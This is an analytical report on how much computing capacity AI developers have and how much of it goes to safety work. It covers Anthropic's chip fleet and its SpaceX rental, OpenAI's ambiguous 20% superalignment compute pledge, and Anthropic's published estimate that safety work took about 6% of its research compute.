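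Developers can make a large run less fragile by training several copies of the model in parallel. For example, a run on 2,048 GPUs might have 16 copies, each spread over 128 GPUs. If the scheduler recalled one GPU, the run could drop the copy that used it and continue with the other 15. But that copy's other 127 GPUs would sit idle until a replacement arrived, so losing one GPU would still reduce the run's capacity by 6%.

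Slow network connections rule out many of the free machines for training. The 1,100 GPUs at Ant Group were divided among 223 models, about five each, and the free ones were not necessarily close together. Aryl lent servers only within a single data centre to ensure fast connections between them. Gao and colleagues put typical links between data centres at 10 to 200 gigabits per second.

A 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending it once over such a link takes at least 2.6 seconds at the top speed and 51 seconds at the lowest. In the ROSE tests, a round of rollouts for a model of this size took about 16 minutes, so even the slower transfer would have added little time. A pre-training run that exchanged that much data every few seconds would spend much of its time waiting.

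Spare inference capacity can still help a large training run indirectly. If evaluations and small experiments occupy part of a well-connected training cluster, the company can move them to borrowed inference machines and give their GPUs to the large run. At DeepSeek, this could have freed up to 410 GPUs on average. But when customers returned in the morning, the company would have to either stop the small jobs until night or move them back to the training cluster, which would take those GPUs away from the large run.

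Many safety evaluations are easy to interrupt, so they suit borrowed machines. But if a company runs them only on borrowed machines, they will be the first jobs to stop when customer demand rises. The launch of a popular model could leave no machines for safety evaluations when the company most needs the results.

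## Anthropic's mix of chips, sites and suppliers

Machines can switch between inference and training within seconds when both jobs already run on the same type of chip. Anthropic uses three types of chip, rents them from several suppliers and has ordered far more capacity than it has received. Moving its compute can also require rewriting software, renting from a competitor or waiting for a data center to be built.

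### The fleet at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Like Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, this one starts from a power figure, but the evidence is weaker. The figure of 1.4 GW comes from a memo OpenAI sent to investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor's capacity look small. Epoch AI therefore gave the figure a wide interval of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

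About half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips and the rest to Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. The Nvidia and Google fleets probably do similar amounts of computing per watt, so the analysts combined them:

- 52% × 1,377 MW × 762 H100e per MW ≈ 545,000 H100e of Trainium2
- 48% × 1,377 MW × 977 H100e per MW ≈ 646,000 H100e of Nvidia GPUs and TPUs

The estimate depends less on the exact mix of chips than on the total power. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

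Most of the Trainium2 chips were probably in Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built to supply Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that Rainier's Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of the year. This is about 39% of Anthropic's estimated capacity. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e, but it is less clear that Anthropic was its only user.

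Together, the two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium, which is consistent with the 545,000 above. This is only a partial check, because the analysts used Rainier's size to choose the 52%. Amazon's own total provides a more independent check. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, Anthropic would have had about 58% of those chips, which is plausible for Amazon's largest outside customer for the chip.

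### Three quarters of OpenAI's power, 42% of its spending

Anthropic's 1.4 GW of capacity was about three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW, but its reported cloud spending in 2025, $6.8 billion, was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests four possible reasons. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, or used chips that do less computing per watt. The power and spending figures may also count different things.

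Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, supports the first reason. It puts 2025 compute and infrastructure spending at $7.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore spent about $5 billion in the second half of 2025, more than twice as much as in the first half.

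The year-end falls between two half-years in which Anthropic spent at annual rates of $9.9 billion and $17.9 billion. Their geometric mean, about $13.3 billion, is a reasonable estimate of the rate on 31 December:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 74% |
| Computing capacity, end of 2025 | 1.19 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 68% |
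| Annual rate of spending, end of 2025 | $13.3 billion | $24.4 billion | 55% |
| Reported cloud spending during 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 42% |

Late growth explains much of the gap, and Trainium2's lower efficiency explains a little more. A difference in price could explain the rest. These figures imply that at year-end Anthropic paid about $1.28 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.60. Trainium chips and TPUs usually cost less than Nvidia's chips, so a 20% discount is plausible. But the memo could be wrong. If Anthropic had 1.1 GW instead of 1.4 GW, the two companies would have paid about the same price.

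### Moving work between chip families

A safety team whose tools run only on Nvidia GPUs couldn't immediately use the Indiana campus, however many chips were available there. It would first have to adapt its software to run on another type of chip.

Developers write most of a model's code in a general framework, and a compiler translates it for each type of chip. The most demanding operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, often depend on kernels, which are small programs that control how a chip moves and processes data. Engineers tune each kernel for a particular chip design. A kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, doesn't run on a Trainium2 or a TPU, so engineers have to find an equivalent or write a new one.

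Engineers then have to check the program's numerical results. Two correct versions of a program can give slightly different answers because different chips may round results differently or add numbers in a different order. Engineers run the same inputs on both chips, compare the intermediate results, and train small models on each to see whether their progress diverges. An error too small to notice in one answer can still spoil a long training run.

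Reinforcement learning needs extra care if the model makes its attempts on one type of chip and the developer updates its parameters on another. The model may assign different probabilities to the same word on the two chips, so the update would rely on a slightly wrong record of how likely the model was to choose that word.

Memory affects how engineers divide a model among chips. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at one byte each. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the model needs at least two servers. Amazon's standard server with 16 Trainium2 chips has about 1.5 TB and could hold the whole model.

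The network may also require the work to be divided differently among chips. Unlike the GPUs in a GB200 NVL72, a TPU connects directly only to its neighbours in a grid, so a division that works well on one network can leave chips on the other waiting for data.

Ported code can therefore run correctly but too slowly to be worthwhile. If a job ran at 40% utilisation on Nvidia GPUs and 20% on Trainium2, the 470,000 H100e in Indiana would do as much of that work as 235,000 H100e of Nvidia GPUs.

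Anthropic has already done much of the work of porting Claude between chips. It wrote in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. It can probably move a released Claude model between them much faster than a new experimental design, which may need kernels that exist for only one chip. The time also depends on how well the new chip's compiler supports the model's operations, so no single porting time applies to every transfer.

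Engineers can also port software while they wait for hardware. Anthropic has agreed to use AMD's MI450 chips and expects the first in 2027. If the software is ready by then, porting won't add to the transfer time.

### The SpaceX rental

In early 2026, Anthropic needed more chips quickly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annualized rate in the first quarter (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Because of the shortage, Anthropic had limited how much customers could use Claude.

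On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The site belonged to SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Anthropic expected to get more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". Epoch AI counts the site as about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

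The companies expanded the deal two weeks later. On 20 May, Anthropic's Tom Brown wrote that the company would add GB200s at a second site, Colossus 2, throughout June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. SpaceX disclosed the same day that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while capacity increased (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

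The fees suggest that Anthropic expected all the capacity agreed by then to be available by July, about two months after the first announcement. Anthropic raised its usage limits on 6 May itself, but it also attributed the increase to its other recent compute deals, so the new limits don't prove that the Memphis chips were already working. Epoch AI described Colossus 1 as in use by Anthropic in September but gave no start date.

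The transfer was fast partly because SpaceX had already moved its most important job, training, to Colossus 2. Musk gave this as his reason for being willing to lease Colossus 1, according to *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a less flattering account from Bloomberg, in which SpaceX had run into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. The site contains H100s, H200s and GB200s.

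These problems would matter less for serving Claude subscribers, Anthropic's stated purpose, than for a large training run. Anthropic also had software for Nvidia GPUs already.

The stated purpose doesn't show which of Anthropic's activities gained compute. According to Tom's Hardware, the company manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. Serving subscribers on the Memphis chips could free other chips for research.

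Anthropic seems to have paid more to get compute quickly. SpaceX's later deal with Google is priced at $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000 H100e, which is Colossus 1 plus about 40,000 GB200s at Colossus 2. The actual split between the two sites is unknown, and the older chips at Colossus 1 may have been cheaper. Still, $4.50 is about three and a half times what Anthropic appears to have paid at the end of 2025. The company's prospectus also acknowledges that short-term compute usually costs more per unit.

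The rental transferred computing capacity from SpaceX to Anthropic without adding any chips to the world's supply. Under a policy that measured only SpaceX's available compute, this would have counted as a large reduction, even though a competitor was using the same machines. If one developer paused its training and rented out the idle chips, another could be using them within a couple of months.

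The deal's maximum value had grown to $84.5 billion by September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The October prospectus put it at $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December.

### From an order to a working site

Anthropic could start using Colossus 1 quickly because the building, power supply and chips were already there. Its other deals have taken longer:

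| Source of capacity | Time | What existed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | One to two months | A working site with chips |
| Nearly 1 GW from Amazon | Up to about eight months from the April 2026 agreement | An existing supplier with sites under development |
| Over 1 GW of leased TPUs | A little more than a year for all deliveries | Finance and an order for the chips |
| Capacity bought for future growth | 12 to 18 months ahead | A purchase agreement |

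The Amazon row shows planned capacity, not confirmed deliveries. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years in April for up to 5 GW. In May, Anthropic said nearly 1 GW of this would arrive by the end of 2026. Amazon was already expanding the Indiana campus, which Epoch AI estimates gained about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year.

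A large chip order adds capacity gradually, as Anthropic's TPUs show. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company set up to borrow money, buy TPU racks and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Anthropic can use the first racks long before the last ones arrive if it has data center space for them.

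Anthropic is arranging those places separately. In November 2025, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Fluidstack, a cloud company, is to lease five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power for Anthropic's use. The sites' developers borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction began. Developers have to secure land, permits, electrical equipment and a large grid connection, so Anthropic and Fluidstack work with several of them at once. Chips can't be used for safety research until their building is ready.

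Even unusually fast construction takes months. Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, according to The Tech Capital (2026). Epoch AI's dates suggest that those 122 days covered only the first 100,000 GPUs, which were ready in September 2024. The next 100,000 were online by about February 2025. At Colossus 2, the second 110,000 GPUs came about six months after the first 110,000. New hardware can cause further delays. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months after delivery.

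Anthropic's spending shows that a lot of capacity has arrived despite these waits. According to Epoch AI, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

### What the contracts allow

Long contracts limit how soon Anthropic can stop paying for chips or change to another supplier:

| Supplier | Hardware | Stated amount | When Anthropic can normally leave |
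|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | April and May 2027 |
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161.2 billion | At the end of five-year leases |
| Microsoft | Mainly Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | April 2036 |

Anthropic can end its contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon early if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach. Otherwise, it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it doesn't use the chips. Reuters calculated from an earlier draft of the prospectus that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned spending either couldn't be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

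Like OpenAI, Anthropic can still choose how to use most of its rented chips. But if its safety researchers needed Nvidia GPUs, Anthropic would have to port their software, move other work off its Nvidia chips, or rent more GPUs while still paying for the TPUs.

The SpaceX agreements are easier for both sides to leave. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the terms the two companies disclosed. Under the earlier version, either company could have given notice from about August 2026 and ended the deal by early November. Under the October version, the earliest dates for giving notice are in January and March 2027, and the agreements end 90 days later. Musk had described the original arrangement as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

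SpaceX can therefore take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity at three months' notice from early 2027. Musk also claimed the right to take back the chips if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. A safety project that needed the Memphis chips for two years would depend on SpaceX continuing to provide them.

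The exceptions are the machines that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Claude to their own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimated the size of this group from the $360 million that Anthropic paid these partners in 2025 as their share of revenue. That suggests sales of roughly $1 billion through their platforms, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Because most of Anthropic's compute went to research, those sales used only about 10% of the total, or around 120,000 H100e if the same share applied at the end of the year.

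That percentage may have changed in 2026. OpenAI's criticism of Anthropic's accounting implies that cloud partners brought in somewhat more than 25% of Anthropic's revenue early in the year. Compute for paying customers was at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half. If cloud partners used a quarter of that compute, their machines accounted for about 7% of total compute spending. The number of machines could still have grown, because total compute spending was nearly four times as high as in the first half of 2025.

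## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to superalignment

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, it promised to set aside a fixed amount of compute for the team. A fixed amount soon becomes a small share of a company's compute when the total grows several times over in a year, as OpenAI's has. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it, and people familiar with the team's work said it never received the promised compute.

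### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge in two ways. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the post and led the new team, began by announcing the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the post, they promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions.

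The pledge covers 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", so compute it bought after the announcement doesn't count. The four years end in July 2027. The pledge is also narrower than safety in general, because OpenAI wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and other harms.

OpenAI didn't say whether "secured" meant only the chips it was running in July 2023 or also those it had under contract. It also didn't say whether the 20% was a stock (a fifth of the chips, held for four years) or a flow (a fifth of some number of accelerator-hours, to be used at any time before the deadline). It was also unclear who would get the compute. The first version of the pledge suggests it would go to the new team, but right after the second version, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and added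 that it expected "many teams to contribute".

OpenAI also named no one to check the pledge and did not promise to report on it. It set a stricter standard for the research, requiring a solution to come with evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

At the time, Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

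### The refused requests for GPUs

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. He relied on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work.

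According to his account, each team at OpenAI also had a compute budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more GPUs between reviews could ask for "flex" compute. According to the sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, even though the team's regular budget was far below what it expected from the pledge. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

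The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the compute shortage had prevented more ambitious work.

The sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting compute began. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, the boardroom dispute can't be the main reason for the shortage.

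Leike supported part of this account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement and the six sources' accounts are good evidence of a shortage, but nobody gave a number of GPUs or a percentage. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

### "20% each year" or "5% a year"

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1 or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

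These readings differ by much more than they appear to. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. The fleet was probably smaller in July, so this is a generous stand-in for the chips OpenAI was running when it made the pledge. A fifth of it is 20,600 H100e:

- 20% each year: 20,600 H100e × 8,760 hours × 4 years ≈ 722 million H100e-hours
- 5% a year: 5,150 H100e × 8,760 hours × 4 years ≈ 180 million H100e-hours
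- 1% for three years, then 17%: (3 × 1,030 + 17,510) H100e × 8,760 hours ≈ 180 million H100e-hours

OpenAI later used roughly 185 million H100-hours for the final training run of GPT-4.5. It had promised superintelligence alignment about that much compute over four years if it meant 5% a year, or about four times as much if it meant 20% each year.

The same calculation shows how much of the company's capacity each reading would have taken up:

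| Reading | H100e set aside, 2023 to 2025 | Share of fleet, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% a year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% at first, most in the fourth year | 1,030 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |

(Epoch AI gives OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 as 384,000 H100e in one place and 386,000 in another. The table uses the larger figure.)

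Kahn's report rules out the reading that OpenAI pledged 20% each year, at least if the compute was for the team. The team would then have had about 20,600 H100e from the start, and all the sources agreed that it had far less. But a team with 5,150 H100e would also have been far below 20%, and OpenAI would still have been keeping its promise if the pledge meant 5% a year. The article shows that OpenAI had not provided the compute by May 2024. It does not show that OpenAI missed its deadline, because only ten of the 48 months had passed when it disbanded the team.

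OpenAI's plan gave it a reason to spend most of the compute late. It intended to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it with "vast amounts of compute". But the team had to run experiments before it could build that system, and OpenAI was refusing it GPUs for them. OpenAI also does not seem to have told the team about any plan to save the compute for 2027.

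### A fixed promise in a growing fleet

The share in the top row of the table falls from 20% to 1.2% entirely because OpenAI's fleet grew. The share at the end of 2025 was between 0.9% and 1.6%, given Epoch AI's uncertainty about the size of the fleet.

Year-end figures slightly overstate the fall in share, because chips are used throughout the year. The 20,600 H100e would have been 9.6% of OpenAI's average capacity in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. If research's share of chips matched its share of spending, they would have been about 13% of research compute in 2024 and just under 5% in 2025.

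The share also depends on whether compute is measured in power or in H100e. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that is 40 MW. By the end of 2025, 40 MW was 2.1% of the company's power, almost twice the share calculated from H100e, because newer chips do more computing per watt. If OpenAI had reserved 40 MW for the researchers and replaced the old chips with typical ones from its 2025 fleet, they would have had about 37,000 H100e instead of 20,600.

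All these figures are based on the assumption that "secured" meant chips already running. Cloud companies sell capacity years in advance, so OpenAI may have had far more under contract in July 2023. If it had already contracted for everything it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth of that would be about 77,000 H100e, or 4.4% of the fleet a year later. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer without seeing the contracts.

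Many people understood the pledge as a share of OpenAI's current compute, which would grow with the fleet. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which is easy to read as including future purchases. Quartz shortened it to 20% of the company's computing power. At the end of 2025, 20% of the whole fleet was about 349,000 H100e, 17 times the fixed amount.

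A fixed promise of compute also takes a smaller share of a growing company's capacity the longer the company waits. To provide all 722 million H100e-hours in one year, OpenAI would need 82,400 H100e. Its planned 2026 compute spending would rent an average of about 3.4 million at 2025 prices, so even the larger reading of the pledge would take only about 2.4% of the year's capacity, or about 3% after the rise in rental prices. OpenAI could therefore still keep the promise before July 2027 without much disruption. But the hours would be less useful than if they had arrived in 2023, because researchers would have had no chance to learn from early experiments and choose better ones.

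If superalignment researchers had used exactly 5,150 H100e throughout 2024 and 2025, they would have used about 0.9% of OpenAI's compute over the two years. Whether a 1% share would fulfill the pledge therefore depends on the dates it covers and on what OpenAI meant.

### What changed in 2024

Two months after Kahn's article, Brian Schatz and four other US senators (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. If the answer was yes, OpenAI was asked to describe the steps it was taking. The senators asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a percentage.

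Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told US lawmakers that the company would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources toward safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). In the letter itself, he referred to at least 20% of the resources OpenAI "had secured", and wrote that the company had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not one team. Altman wrote on 1 August, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

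The wording changed as follows:

| Statement | 20% of what | For what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| US Senate, July 2024 | "Its computing resources" | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

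OpenAI can reasonably argue that the Superalignment team was never certain to get all of the pledged compute, because it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI could then have shown that other teams were using the compute for superintelligence alignment, and neither Kwon's answer on the pledge nor Altman's post gave a figure for that use.

The purpose of the compute did change. In 2023, OpenAI had distinguished superintelligence alignment from its work on current models and everyday harms, and the 2024 wording covers both. If OpenAI used 3,000 H100e for superintelligence alignment and 18,000 for testing current models and filtering their output, it would fall 85% short of a 20,600 H100e target under the original pledge. Under the 2024 wording, all 21,000 would count, and OpenAI would exceed the target. Altman also wrote "efforts" where the senators had asked about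 research, which could include compute used for monitoring. The total could then rise as more people used ChatGPT, even if safety researchers got no more compute.

Altman's version is stricter in one way because it leaves out the word "secured", and a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources would be far more than a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. He probably didn't mean to promise this, since he introduced the sentence as something OpenAI had already said "last July", but his post still made the pledge harder to interpret. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported that OpenAI would allocate "up to 20%", although the pledge was for at least 20%.

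OpenAI's defence of the broader purpose rests on the approach to AI safety that Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, argued for after Leike resigned: rigorous testing and a close feedback loop between testing and development. If the best way to learn how to control future models is to work on present ones, the 2023 distinction matters less, and some compute spent on current models also helps with superintelligence. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its staff. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported that OpenAI said it had moved the superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would not work in isolation. But he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

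That may be a sound way to organise research, but the 2024 statements keep the 2023 pledge's 20% figure while counting a wider range of work towards it. The reorganisation also made the original pledge harder to check, because there was no longer a single team's budget to look at. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes the safety and security work for which OpenAI paused its most capable models in September 2026. That work would easily fit the 2024 wording, but whether it fits the 2023 wording would depend on what each project was for.

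### Wording that outsiders could have checked

OpenAI could have removed most of the ambiguity in a few sentences. On the 20%-each-year reading, they might have looked like this:

*From 1 August 2023 to 31 July 2027, OpenAI will use at least 180 million H100e-hours a year for research on aligning superintelligent AI. Work on the safety of current products does not count. An outside auditor will publish the total each year.*

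Stating the promise as a number of chip-hours makes clear whether it is a stock or a flow, and an annual minimum stops OpenAI from leaving most of the work until the fourth year. The auditor counts projects rather than one department's budget, so any team can contribute. The auditor should count only hours in which a job was running, or OpenAI could keep the promise by assigning chips that nobody used. Research that helps both current and future models would still be hard to classify, so OpenAI would need to publish its rule for such work before the count began.

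Publishing the number of hours would have let competitors work out the size of OpenAI's fleet, which it hadn't disclosed in 2023. OpenAI could have shown the base figure to the auditor confidentially and published only the fraction of the promised hours it had delivered.

OpenAI could have made the commitment grow with the company by promising 20% of the accelerator-hours it used for research each quarter. In 2025 that would have averaged about 90,000 H100e, more than four times the fixed amount. It could also have promised a minimum number of hours, so that it couldn't reach the percentage just by pausing other research.

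OpenAI already reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, so it could have published these reports on the same schedule. If the first had come out in October 2023, the Superalignment team would have learned within three months whether to expect 20,600, 5,150 or 1,030 H100e, and could have planned its experiments accordingly.

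## Anthropic's measurement of safety work at 6% of research compute

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research between 13 and 20 July 2026. It published the estimate on 17 September, together with measurements of how much of its research Claude does and how closely it monitors its AI agents. OpenAI's 20%, by contrast, was a promise about compute it would provide later.

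Anthropic separately measured research carried out by AI, where safety work took about 12% of the compute. Both percentages are shares of research compute, which excludes the machines that serve customers, though some press reports did not make that distinction.

### What Anthropic counted as safety

Many jobs make a model both safer and more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it easier to control and more useful to customers. Soni reported that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If Anthropic judged that instruction training did this, the 6% would include none of the compute used for that training.

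IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes a broader exclusion, in which work that advanced both safety and capability didn't count as safety at all. If a job helps safety more than capability, Anthropic could count all of it as safety under Soni's version but none of it under IT之家's. Soni's wording is more specific, so it is probably closer to the actual rule.

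Anthropic called its estimates conservative because of this rule. That description fits evenly balanced jobs, but counting a mostly-safety job in full raises the safety share. If a third of the safety compute went to jobs that were 60% about safety, counting only that 60% would lower the share from 6% to 5.2%.

IT之家 also reported that Anthropic left out the compute used for safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous content or behaviour. The 6% therefore excludes at least some monitoring compute. One Anthropic monitoring system reviews the finished work of the company's agents and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to human reviewers. It flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must check 50 to 100 million a week. The 6% may or may not include this system's compute, depending on whether Anthropic treats the system as a safety classifier.

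IT之家 doesn't explain how Anthropic assigned individual computing jobs to safety or capability, though it does describe how the company measured Claude's part in research. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the work in each category was done, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. That method alone can't produce a compute share, because one task might need a laptop and another 50,000 chips.

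### What the 12% refers to

Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. A reader would reasonably take this to mean all of the company's compute. The report also presents two separate results as a range and describes safety work as monitoring, some of which Anthropic had left out of its measurement.

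EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the right denominator for the 6% but wrongly presents the 12% as the share of Anthropic's research compute used by its AI agents. If that were correct, the share of the agents' compute that went to safety would be unknown.

Soni, IT之家 and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all give the 12% as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. Anthropic's explanation of why its figures were conservative supports them. Counting evenly balanced work as capability work lowers a safety share, but it has no effect on how much research AI carries out. The correct reading is therefore almost certainly this one:

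| Result | Compute counted as safety | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% | All safety research | All compute used for AI research |
| About 12% | Safety research carried out by AI | Compute used for research carried out by AI |

AI-driven research is part of all research, so adding the two percentages would count some safety compute twice. But together they limit how large AI-driven research could have been. If *x* is its share of research compute and *s* is safety's share of the remaining research, then:

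6% = 12% × *x* + *s* × (1 − *x*)

| Assumed AI-driven share of research compute (*x*) | Safety's share of the remaining research (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 0% |

AI-driven research couldn't have taken much more than half of research compute, because its safety work alone would then have exceeded 6% of the total. Rounding in the published figures raises this limit to about 57%. Anthropic's finding that Claude "leads" 26% of its research doesn't settle what share of compute AI-driven research took, because it measures work in August, not compute in July.

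The safety share may have been higher for AI-driven research because of how large training runs were classed. If Anthropic counted them as human-led, they would add a lot of compute to the denominator of the 6% figure and none to that of the 12% figure. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence that Claude gives more attention to safety than Anthropic's staff do. It is also unclear whether "research carried out by AI" includes the experiments that agents start or only the inference needed to run the agents.

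### Safety's share of all compute

Converting the 6% into a share of all compute requires estimating how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. A starting point is the 66% of spending that Tom's Hardware gave for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, though this is a minimum. Free access to Claude took at most another 7%.

Internal use includes more than research, since staff in sales or finance also use Claude. The research share could therefore be below 66%. It could also be higher if free access took very little compute. Three assumptions give the following results:

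| Assumed research share of all compute | Reason for the assumption | Safety's share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Much of the internal use wasn't research | 3.0% |
| 66% | All training, research and internal use counts as research | 4.0% |
| 73% | As above, and free access took almost no compute | 4.4% |

All three results are below the bottom of Bloomberg's range. Safety research would have taken 6% of Anthropic's total compute only if the company had used all its compute for research that week.

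The conversion combines a spending share from January to June with a compute share from one week in July. If Anthropic's research ran on more expensive chips than its customer service, research would have a smaller share of accelerator-hours than of spending, and the safety share would be lower too. About 4% is a reasonable central estimate, but Anthropic's compute is not known precisely enough to justify the decimal places.

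Four percent is still a lot of money. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, and 4% of that is about $30 million a week. At the average rate for the first half of the year, it would be about $14 million a week. The true amount for mid-July was probably between the two.

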